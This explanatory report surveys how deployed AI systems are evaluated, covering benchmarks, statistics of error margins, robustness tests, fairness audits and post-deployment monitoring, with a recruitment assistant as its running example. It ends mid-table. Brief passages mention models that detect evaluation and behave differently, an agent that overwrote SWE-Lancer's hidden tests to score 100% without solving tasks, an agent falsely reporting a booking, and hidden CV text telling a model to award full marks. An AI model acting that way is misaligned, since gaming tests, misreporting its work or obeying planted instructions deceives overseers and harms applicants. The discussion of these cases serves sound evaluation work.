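# Types of AI model evaluation and the recurring costs of testing deployed systems

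## What it means to evaluate a deployed AI system

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how it behaves and judging the result against some purpose. Companies evaluate a system to decide whether to release it, buyers to choose between products, and regulators and outside researchers to check what companies claim. Much of this work happens before release, but an organisation may test a product many more times afterwards, because it changes the system and users bring requests that nobody planned for.

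Suppose a supermarket chain receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it sets up a recruitment assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies. The assistant answers applicants' questions about shifts, pay and the hiring process. It also scores each application from 0 to 100, and recruiters use the scores to decide whom to interview.

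### The model and the system around it

A developer trained the language model and sells access to it. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. Applicants interact with a deployed system, which consists of the model, the chain's written instructions, the policy documents the model consults, the applicant database, a filter that blocks certain replies, and the recruiters who act on the scores.

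Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent boundary between "AI model" and "AI system". They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Similarly, under *Recital 97* of the European Union's AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Agents carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, and the European Commission normally counts them as systems because they normally have an interface.

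The distinction between a model and the system built on it can determine who is to blame for the output. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese court that convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because the components they had added drew out the behaviour.

A good model can also work badly inside a poor system. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, the programming agent that Anthropic builds on its Claude models, complained for weeks that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions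 left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the code worse. None of these changes affected the interface through which outside programmers use the same models directly.

The company at first could not reproduce the problems in its own tests. Engineers had tested the short-reply instruction for several weeks and seen no loss. They later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3%.

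The surrounding software can help as well as harm, and the same software may help one model and not another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that shapes how it works and can let it act as an agent. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the top score on one of the measured properties but made no detectable difference to GPT-4o. With a sample of 180 across twelve combinations of model and scaffold, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o, so it is better evidence that scaffolds matter than that they have no effect on some models. Either way, the developer's published scores give the supermarket chain a reason to try a model, but they do not measure the recruitment assistant.

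### The parts of an evaluation

Evaluations have much the same structure, even when they test very different things. The smallest unit is the test case, which is one input or task with a way of judging the result. For the assistant, a test case might be the question "Can I work weekends only?" paired with the answer in the chain's hiring policy. Each attempt at a test case is a run, or a "trial" in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A language model's output varies between runs, so testers often run each case several times. An organisation's evaluation suite is the collection of test cases, scoring rules and software that it maintains and runs repeatedly.

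An evaluation result depends on the conditions of the run, including the model version, the instructions, the available tools and the question format. Changing the instructions, tools or question format can affect the result as much as changing the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a model's score on a bias test rose from 90% to 99% when the same questions were asked without multiple-choice options. For agents, the conditions also include the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do. If one team tests its model in a very good scaffold and another tests a different model in a mediocre one, nobody can tell how much of the gap in scores comes from the models.

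A score reported without its test conditions is hard to use, and such scores are common. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Next comes a scoring method. Where possible it compares the output with ground truth, the answer or outcome that the testers accept as correct. There are three common ways to do it:

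- An exact check is a fixed rule in software, for instance whether the assistant gave the right closing date. It is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can fail a good answer that its author did not foresee. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, and failed the test as written.
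- Human graders can judge whether a reply to a worried applicant is clear and courteous. They are slow and expensive, and testers usually treat their judgement as the standard for the other methods.
- A model judge is a language model that scores another system's outputs. It copes with free text in large quantities, though its verdicts vary.

In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The network's ten members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

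Testers also have to choose what to score. An agent may write that it has booked an interview when the calendar shows no booking, and for most purposes the calendar is what counts. It is harder to judge how well the assistant scores applications. The chain can compare the assistant's scores with its recruiters' scores, but recruiters make mistakes and disagree with each other, and nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

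The scores are then combined into a summary number, and there is usually more than one to choose from. The network's guide illustrates this with hiring. A firm that fears missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of all strong candidates that the system picks. A firm that wants to keep weak ones out should look at precision, the share of those picked who are strong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong. With a low cut-off, the assistant selects 150 people, 75 of them strong, which gives a recall of 75% and a precision of 50%. With a higher cut-off, it selects 60 people, 48 of them strong, so precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 48%. The model is the same in both cases, and which result is better depends on what the chain wants.

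When evaluators run an agent several times, they can measure how often it succeeds every time or how often it succeeds at least once. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. Anthropic's engineers recommend the first measure for agents that serve customers, who expect them to work every time, and the second for tools where one success is enough.

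An evaluation ends with a decision to release the assistant, hold it back, move the cut-off, or change the model. In practice, the chain should identify that decision before testing because, according to the network's guide, the purpose of an evaluation shapes everything from the choice of test to how evaluators report the result. If no possible score would change what the chain does, it has little reason to pay for the test.

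### Four questions about one assistant

The chain can ask at least four different things about its assistant, and each has its own family of tests.

| Family | Question | What the chain might do |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Does it do the task well on average? | Put 500 fixed questions to the assistant and count the correct answers |
| Robustness test | Does it still do so when inputs or conditions change? | Ask the same questions with spelling mistakes or in informal English, and measure the fall |
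| Fairness audit | Does it treat groups alike? | Compare the shares of women and men who score above the cut-off |
| Stress test | Where does it break under severe or rare conditions? | Send a month's applications in an hour, or hide text in a CV that tells the model to award full marks |

A good answer to one question does not settle the others. An assistant that answers 95% of the 500 test questions correctly may make most of its errors with applicants who write in a second language, and the average will not show this. Many organisations still begin with benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST recognises that benchmarks cannot serve every purpose but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

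The families overlap. *Safety Under Scaffolding* measures fairness with a bias benchmark, then changes the test conditions, which also makes it a robustness test. In a pilot programme, NIST (2025) tested AI applications with prepared prompts, with a "red team" that tried to make the applications break their rules, and with people who used them in an ordinary way. NIST's instructions to the red team described the work as stress testing, yet the results from all three methods went into one index of "contextual robustness", meaning how well a system maintains its performance across real-world circumstances. It makes more sense to sort tests by the question they answer than by their method.

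Usage also varies from field to field. Engineers who run websites mostly use "stress test" to mean handling many requests at once, while security specialists are more likely to mean an attack. The international network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation", but notes in a footnote that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the broad term and defines testing as one method among several, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring a characteristic. In August 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to define these words in its request for comments on its *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

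### Before release and after it

The chain can ask all four questions before any applicant has used the assistant, and again once thousands have. The controlled setting of tests before release makes them repeatable but also limits them. Testers have to guess what users will ask. A system may answer the same input differently on another day, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. After release, the inputs may also change, which is a form of drift.

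*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST, March 2026) gives the most careful definition so far of measurement after deployment. "Post-deployment" is the time after a system enters at least partial working operation. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement in that time, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes matters such as economic trends or how widely people adopt AI. Under this definition, testing before release and monitoring differ in timing and setting, not technique. If the chain runs its 500 questions again on the live assistant, that counts as monitoring.

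Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The examples below apply them to the recruitment assistant.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Share of policy questions answered correctly each week |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times and hours offline |
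| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often recruiters overrule a score |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Hidden instructions in applicants' CVs |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the chain keeps the records that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects beyond the system | Whether employers who share a model all turn down the same people |

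The last category does not quite fit the definition, because a chain that monitors only its own assistant will learn almost nothing about other employers.

Rao and colleagues based their categories on reading and discussion, not experiment. They drafted the categories from 23 papers, partly by using three language models to sort the abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and a larger one with 157 participants, who criticised the draft. Two reviewers assigned the participants' remarks to categories, while the reading list grew to 87 papers. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, while security came up more in the papers. Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention in both. These counts reflect the topics discussed by a largely invited group and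 in a hand-picked set of papers. They are a fair guide to practitioners' worries, but they don't measure which kind of monitoring prevents the most harm. Rao and colleagues present the work as a record of gaps and open questions, and they found that agreed methods and even common terms are still at an early stage.

### Testing and auditing

In an audit, someone checks evidence, including test results, against a stated criterion, such as a law, a technical standard or a company's own policy. NIST's 2025 draft gives the example of assessors who evaluate whether an AI system conforms to a standard. An auditor of the recruitment assistant might run no tests and instead read the chain's test results, logs and record of who approved what.

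A fairness audit is so named because it requires both measurement and judgment. Someone measures the share of each group that scores above the cut-off, for example 30% of one group and 24% of another. Someone must then judge, against a criterion, whether the gap is acceptable.

The relationship between auditing and monitoring is less clear, and Rao and colleagues list it among their open questions. One workshop participant asked what the difference was, and another asked how anyone could trust a company's monitoring of its own compliance. The distinction is at least workable for the supermarket chain. Its weekly count of correct answers is monitoring, and the count becomes audit evidence when someone compares it with a threshold the chain set in advance.

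## Benchmarks: average performance on a fixed set of tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a common scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Each system's result is usually a single number, its average score over all the cases.

A benchmark's cases matter mainly as evidence of a broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability the "phenomenon" and describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for it. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. The supermarket chain needs construct validity too, because it wants to use its recruitment assistant's score on 500 questions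 to predict how the assistant will handle questions that applicants have not asked yet.

### How people make a benchmark

Benchmark makers start by choosing tasks. They can write new ones, reuse exams or older benchmarks, collect requests from real use, or have a language model generate them. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, put unusual effort into Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that they built it because models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to the research group Epoch AI. Scale AI says that to exclude questions a quick web search could answer, the makers used models with search tools to flag suspicious ones, checked those by hand and removed any with answers that were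 easy to find. The first paper announced 3,000 questions, and the finished set has 2,500.

Someone then has to write the correct answers or check existing ones. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from recent Japanese professional exams, but it still needed human reviewers. In early versions, the software had mistaken numbered statements inside a question for the answer options and had copied "continued on the next page" into the question text. The chain can take its answers from its own hiring policy if someone checks that the policy is up to date.

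The scoring rule has to cover outcomes such as refusals. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strict safeguards, declined some test questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked at or near the top when an older model answered those questions in its place. It ranked significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

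Finally, benchmark makers can publish some cases for developers to practise on and hide the rest, to test how a system does on tasks that nobody could tune it for. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines nine benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". Since October 2026, tests with private cases or hidden answers have made up 60% of the index, up from 40% in September.

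### Questions, agent tasks, comparisons and private suites

Question sets are the simplest kind of benchmark. The system answers, and software or a model judge compares the answer with the correct one.

Agent tasks require the system to take actions. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent does simulated customer-service jobs in which it talks to a customer, played by a language model, and has to follow the company's rules. The scoring software compares the final state of the database with the correct one and ignores most of the conversation.

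In a preference comparison, a judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Testers turn many of these verdicts into ratings with the Elo method from chess. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes, where Fable 5.2 stood 67 points above Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 60% of comparisons. Testers can't tell from the lead whether either model's scenes are good enough to use. Judges may also favour the style of their own model family, so Artificial Analysis draws its judges from panels of three models by different developers.

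An organisation's private suite can mix all of these. The chain cannot compare its score on 500 questions of its own with anyone else's score, but it can test the whole deployed system, including its policies and filters, on questions in applicants' own words.

### What a score estimates

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees. The score is then an estimate of how the system would do on the whole pool, and another draw would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the figure would vary from draw to draw. For cases that are simply right or wrong, it is

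√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of cases.

If the assistant answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 3.5 points either way, so the plausible range is 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, 2,000 in this case, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

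The average can also be much more precise than the scores for individual topics. If 25 of the 500 questions concern work permits and the assistant gets 20 of them right, the margin of error for that topic is about 16 points.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the chain writes 100 questions and words each one in five ways, it has 500 cases but much less information than 500 separate questions would give. Miller found that correcting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The margin also doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key, and its reliability depends on how the questions were chosen. A random sample of questions from applicants' emails would fit Miller's assumption far better than 500 questions that a manager thought up.

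### Comparing two versions

Suppose the chain rewrites the assistant's instructions, hoping to raise its score from 80% to 82%. If each version gets a different 500 questions, the difference between the scores has a margin of error of about 4.9 points, which is too wide to detect a 2-point gain. Giving both versions the same questions is better, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the chance variation in difficulty cancels out.

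The margin of error then depends on how often the versions disagree. Suppose only the new version is right on 6% of questions and only the old one is right on 4%, so they disagree on 10%. Each question scores +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.02 and the variance is 0.10 − 0.02², or 0.0996, which gives a margin of about 2.8 points on 500 questions. That is much narrower, but still wider than the 2-point gain.

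Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. It requires a tolerance for false alarms, usually 5%, and a power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, usually 80%. Those choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0996/0.02² ≈ 1,950

The table repeats the calculation for other differences, starting from a score of 80% and keeping the disagreement at 10%.

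| Difference to detect | Questions needed, same set for both versions | Questions needed for each version, separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 900 |
| 3 points | 860 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 6,000 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 24,600 |

With its 500 questions, the chain can expect to detect a change of about 4 points. Running each question several times would reduce the noise from the model's variability, but not from the choice of questions.

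Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of 50 airline tasks from tau-bench and Claude Opus 4 passed 44%, a gap of five tasks. Even if Opus 4.1 passed every task that Opus 4 did and five more, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

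### From the higher score to the better system

A buyer who picks the top system on a leaderboard assumes that a higher score means a better system to deploy. For that to be true, the tasks must represent the buyer's use, the scoring must be correct, the answers must not have been in the training data, and the benchmark must leave room for scores to improve.

Benchmarks often represent real use poorly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took their cases entirely from conveniently available data. One example in the review is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle large ones. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because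 reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately, but the overall pattern is clear.

One benchmark in Artificial Analysis's "Decision Index" is a fairly close public match for the recruitment assistant. It contains 1,500 documents, including résumés, with decisions to make and facts to extract. It would be a sensible place for the chain to look first, but its decisions differ from the chain's, and a résumé may have little in common with an application for a weekend job on the tills.

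The score also leaves out things that matter in real use, such as speed and price. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points. It took an average of 45 minutes per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). An applicant with a question about shifts will not wait that long. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thought the model would not be appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

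The scoring can fail badly even when the tasks look realistic. In the original tau-bench, 38% of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned only empty replies, and it passed 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some later models also scored below 38% in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, including GPT-5 on its medium setting (30%) and o4-mini on its low setting (22%).

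Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent benchmark can go wrong. It lacks task validity if a system can succeed without the ability being tested, as the empty agent did without knowing any airline rules. It lacks outcome validity if its checks accept incorrect work, such as a faulty software fix that passes a thin set of tests. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. Some errors lower agents' scores instead of raising them. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed since the makers wrote the tasks.

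Some benchmarks have better scoring rules. AutomationBench, a set of office tasks from the software company Zapier that includes human resources work, separates objectives, which the agent must achieve, from guardrails, which it must not break. In Artificial Analysis's version, an agent that breaks a guardrail gets zero for the task. Any other agent is scored on the share of objectives it achieved, so an agent that does nothing also gets zero. Work on tau-bench's scoring has also continued. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis adopted a corrected grader for a later benchmark in the tau-bench family, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench's successor, tau2-bench, to compare several ways of scoring the same agents.

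The chain could check its own suite with a version of the empty agent, a dummy assistant that answers every question with "Please contact the recruitment team". If the dummy scores 25%, an assistant's score of 40% is less impressive than it looks.

Contamination is harder to spot. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, and a model that has seen them can score well without having the ability the benchmark tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from OpenAI that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training.

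Developers can also fit a system to a benchmark without seeing the answers, by adjusting it until it handles the quirks of the published tasks. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on this problem, reported that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets and some had none, which encouraged agents that took shortcuts and failed on new tasks. Hidden tests also have to be secure. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% while solving none of the tasks.

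A benchmark made from fresh material, such as the latest exams in *JFinBench*, is initially newer than the training data. The chain's private questions have a similar advantage, but its staff can still overfit by editing the assistant's instructions until it answers all 500 correctly. Withholding 100 of the questions from the people who write the instructions would guard against that.

The room to improve on a benchmark can shrink quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers intended as the last test of its kind, it shrank by about half in roughly a year and a half. In early 2025, models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, according to Scale AI. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that by mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 53%, the highest score until then, even though it refused 9% of the questions.

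Nobody knows exactly what a model would score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) if it answered every question correctly, because the answer key contains errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If so, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score only about 70% on them, and a worse model that had memorised the answer key would beat it. The exam's makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis switched to it in October 2026.

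### Saturation and retirement

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure this for 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then calculated exp(−R²). The result is near 1 when the top five are indistinguishable and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was 0.7 or higher, which means the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

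That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the ordinary formula with its square root, because very large benchmarks would otherwise hardly ever look saturated. A benchmark with 2,500 questions therefore counts as if it had 50. If the top five models on that benchmark range from 90% to 85%, the gap is more than five standard errors under the ordinary formula but less than one under the adjusted formula. When the team tried the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29, which the ordinary formula could lower but not raise.

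Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Larger ones tended to be less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes benchmark size. Keeping test sets private seemed to make no difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against the practice.

Akhtar and colleagues advise makers to decide at the design stage when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. Artificial Analysis makes such decisions about its index in public. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as saturated, and it removed three more benchmarks in October. It had delayed some changes to keep the index stable while several major models came out. Replacing tests makes old and new scores incomparable. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August with 63 points, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led the October version with 58.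 An organisation that renews its own suite can avoid this problem by running the current system on both the old and new questions.

Good replacement benchmarks are also hard to make. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to build meaningful benchmarks for frontier models.

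Saturation can be good news, because top scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark mean that the systems have mastered the task. The chain should be pleased with an assistant that answers 99% of policy questions correctly. Those questions will no longer help it choose between suppliers, but they still make a good regression test, because a fall to 93% after an update would be a clear warning.

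### What flawed benchmarks are good for

Many people who use benchmarks know about these faults. They argue that a rough measure is enough for screening, and that a consistent error does little harm when the aim is to detect change.

Both arguments have some merit. When Artificial Analysis corrected several of its graders in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. A model that scores 20% where others score 80% is probably worth ruling out, whatever errors the answer key contains. Errors matter more among the top-scoring models. Zhu and colleagues cite work on SWE-bench Verified which found that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. The chain could reasonably use public scores to cut twenty models to three, but it should choose among the three with its own questions.

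A flaw in a benchmark is harmless for detecting change only if it affects both versions of a system equally. A wrong answer in the key usually does, since both versions lose the same point. The flaw in tau-bench affects them unequally. If an update makes an airline agent so hesitant that it leaves more requests undone, the agent will fail some tasks that it used to pass, but it will also pass more of the impossible ones, and its average may even rise. The chain would have the same problem if its assistant began referring every difficult question to the recruitment team, and someone would have to read the changed answers to notice.

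## Robustness tests: whether performance survives change

A robustness test measures how far a system's performance falls when inputs or conditions change in a defined way. No system withstands every change. The recruitment assistant may handle spelling mistakes well but struggle with questions that mix English and Polish, so calling it "robust" is of little use to a recruiter without specifying which changes it can handle.

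Researchers also use the word in different senses. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a thesis, uses it loosely for models that still perform well in new settings. The thesis distinguishes this sense from adversarial robustness, which concerns small changes to an input that make a model fail, and from robust statistics, which concerns methods that tolerate outliers. The chain would need a much narrower claim to test, such as that accuracy on policy questions falls by no more than 3 points when applicants make one or two spelling mistakes.

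### Drop, average and worst case

Suppose the chain takes 100 of its questions and writes three variants of each.

| Version | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| With spelling mistakes | 86 |
| In informal English | 84 |
| With the sentences in another order | 88 |

The average accuracy over the changes is 86%, a drop of 4 points from the original. Worst-case accuracy is stricter, because a question counts only if the assistant answers every version of it correctly. It can't be calculated from the table. It is 84% if all the errors fall on the same 16 questions, and 48% if every error falls on a different question, since 52 questions would then have an error. The chain therefore has to keep its results for each question. Even then, "worst case" covers only the versions the chain tried, and adding another could lower the figure but not raise it.

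Accuracy can drop only slightly even when many answers change. If adding spelling mistakes to a 100-question test causes ten new errors and happens to remove six old ones, accuracy falls by only 4 points.

Some researchers instead divide the accuracy after the change by the original accuracy, which gives 86/90, or 0.96. This ratio means little without the original accuracy, because a poor system can still have a high ratio. The dummy assistant, which refers every question to the recruitment team, gets the same score whatever the wording, so its ratio is a perfect 1.

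### Making variants and checking the answers

If a change alters the correct answer but the scoring rule still uses the old one, a correct reply counts as a failure. How to prevent this depends on the kind of change.

**Noise and formatting.** Software can add typing errors or change the layout by a fixed rule. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) altered the data that agents received from their tools. Their software renamed fields, turned 14:00 into 2:00 PM and put an extra layer around database replies. When an agent used a renamed field, the software translated it back before the database received it, so the correct final state stayed the same. Random typing errors can change the correct answer, for example by turning 16 into 18 in a question about the minimum working age, so the software should leave numbers and names alone.

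**Paraphrase.** A language model usually writes the paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five for each task, telling it to imitate the way people type and preserve all the information. Their own examples show how easily a paraphrase can change the meaning. One task was to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase named Paris, so the agent no longer had to work out the city. In another example, a traveller's three checked bags became three bags, which might be hand luggage. A person who answers both versions without seeing the answer key would probably notice such changes.

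Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, audited 251 families of questions, each made up of an original and its variants. They threw out 115 families for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key, or variants that had changed the task. If a test uses thousands of generated paraphrases that nobody has read, some of the "failures" it records are probably faults in the test.

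To test whether performance holds in another place or period, testers collect real inputs from it instead of writing variants. The chain might use questions from applicants in a region where it has just opened stores, or from last year's Christmas hiring. Someone has to write correct answers to these questions from the policy in force at that place and time, because pay and holiday rules may differ. The assistant may also score lower because the new questions are harder. That explanation is less likely if experienced recruiters do equally well on both sets.

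In an **adversarial test**, a person or program searches, within a stated limit, for a change that makes the system fail. For images, the limit is often that the pixel changes must be too small for people to see, so the correct label stays the same. For a CV, the limit might be that the applicant's qualifications and experience stay the same, so hidden text addressed to the model should not change the score. An adversary keeps trying until something works, so average accuracy over random changes is a poor guide to how the system will perform under attack. Severe attacks count as stress tests.

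**Tool failures.** Testers make some of an agent's tools time out or return errors, but keep the task and its correct result the same. If a tool never recovers, the task may become impossible, in which case the scoring rule should accept an honest report of failure.

Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, most often a timeout. In their published pseudocode, the testing software tries up to three times to recover, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a failure reaches the agent on about 2% of calls. This makes the test mild, since an agent that makes 20 calls has only roughly a 35% chance of encountering any failure. Even without injected faults, agents on two research benchmarks almost never finished a run with no failed tool calls, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new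 compute bottleneck* (2026).

### Running the same test again

When testers repeat a test unchanged, the correct answer stays the same and needs no new check. The output may still vary, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues switched this randomness off where providers allowed it, and agents still gave different results. They point to causes such as arithmetic rounding and changing server load. Results may also vary because, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, some providers replace a model behind the same name without notice. Testers should therefore run their repeats close together and record the dates.

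Small failure rates compound over repeated runs, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of independent runs has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with tau-bench in 2024 to measure reliability across repeated runs. It is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Their best agent, built on GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%. The model is long out of date, but the result is still a useful example because the fall is much smaller than it would be if every task had the same 61% chance of success. In that case, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or 1.9%.

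The difference arises because some tasks are much easier than others. Suppose the agent always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and succeeds 48% of the time on the rest. Its average on one run is still 61%, but it would succeed in all eight runs on about 25% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the easy quarter. When Yao and colleagues ran each retail task at least 40 times with another model, GPT-4 Turbo, success rates did vary widely from task to task.

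This matters for the chain because two assistants with the same average can need different fixes. If one always fails on the same few questions about work permits, the chain can send those to a recruiter, but if the other fails occasionally on everything, there is no obvious set of questions to reroute.

Testers estimate pass^k by calculating the share of k-run groups that contain no failure. Suppose an assistant answers a question correctly in five of six runs, and testers want to estimate pass^4. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them avoid the failure, so the estimate is one third. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average. Collecting enough runs is expensive. Hugging Face calculates that eight repeats would raise the cost of a $40,000 evaluation to about $320,000.

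### Easy questions, sixteen times

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published a benchmark that combines repetition with small changes to the question. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The other questions in a family rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. These changes may alter the answer, so each variant has its own answer, but the skill required and the difficulty should stay the same. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept it only if at least three answered correctly.

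Eighteen models answered every question six times. From these runs, the researchers estimated each model's strict score, which is its chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their strict scores averaged 86%. The last column below shows what the strict score would be if a model's errors were spread evenly over all questions and runs.

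| Model | One try | All 16 correct | All 16, if errors were evenly spread |
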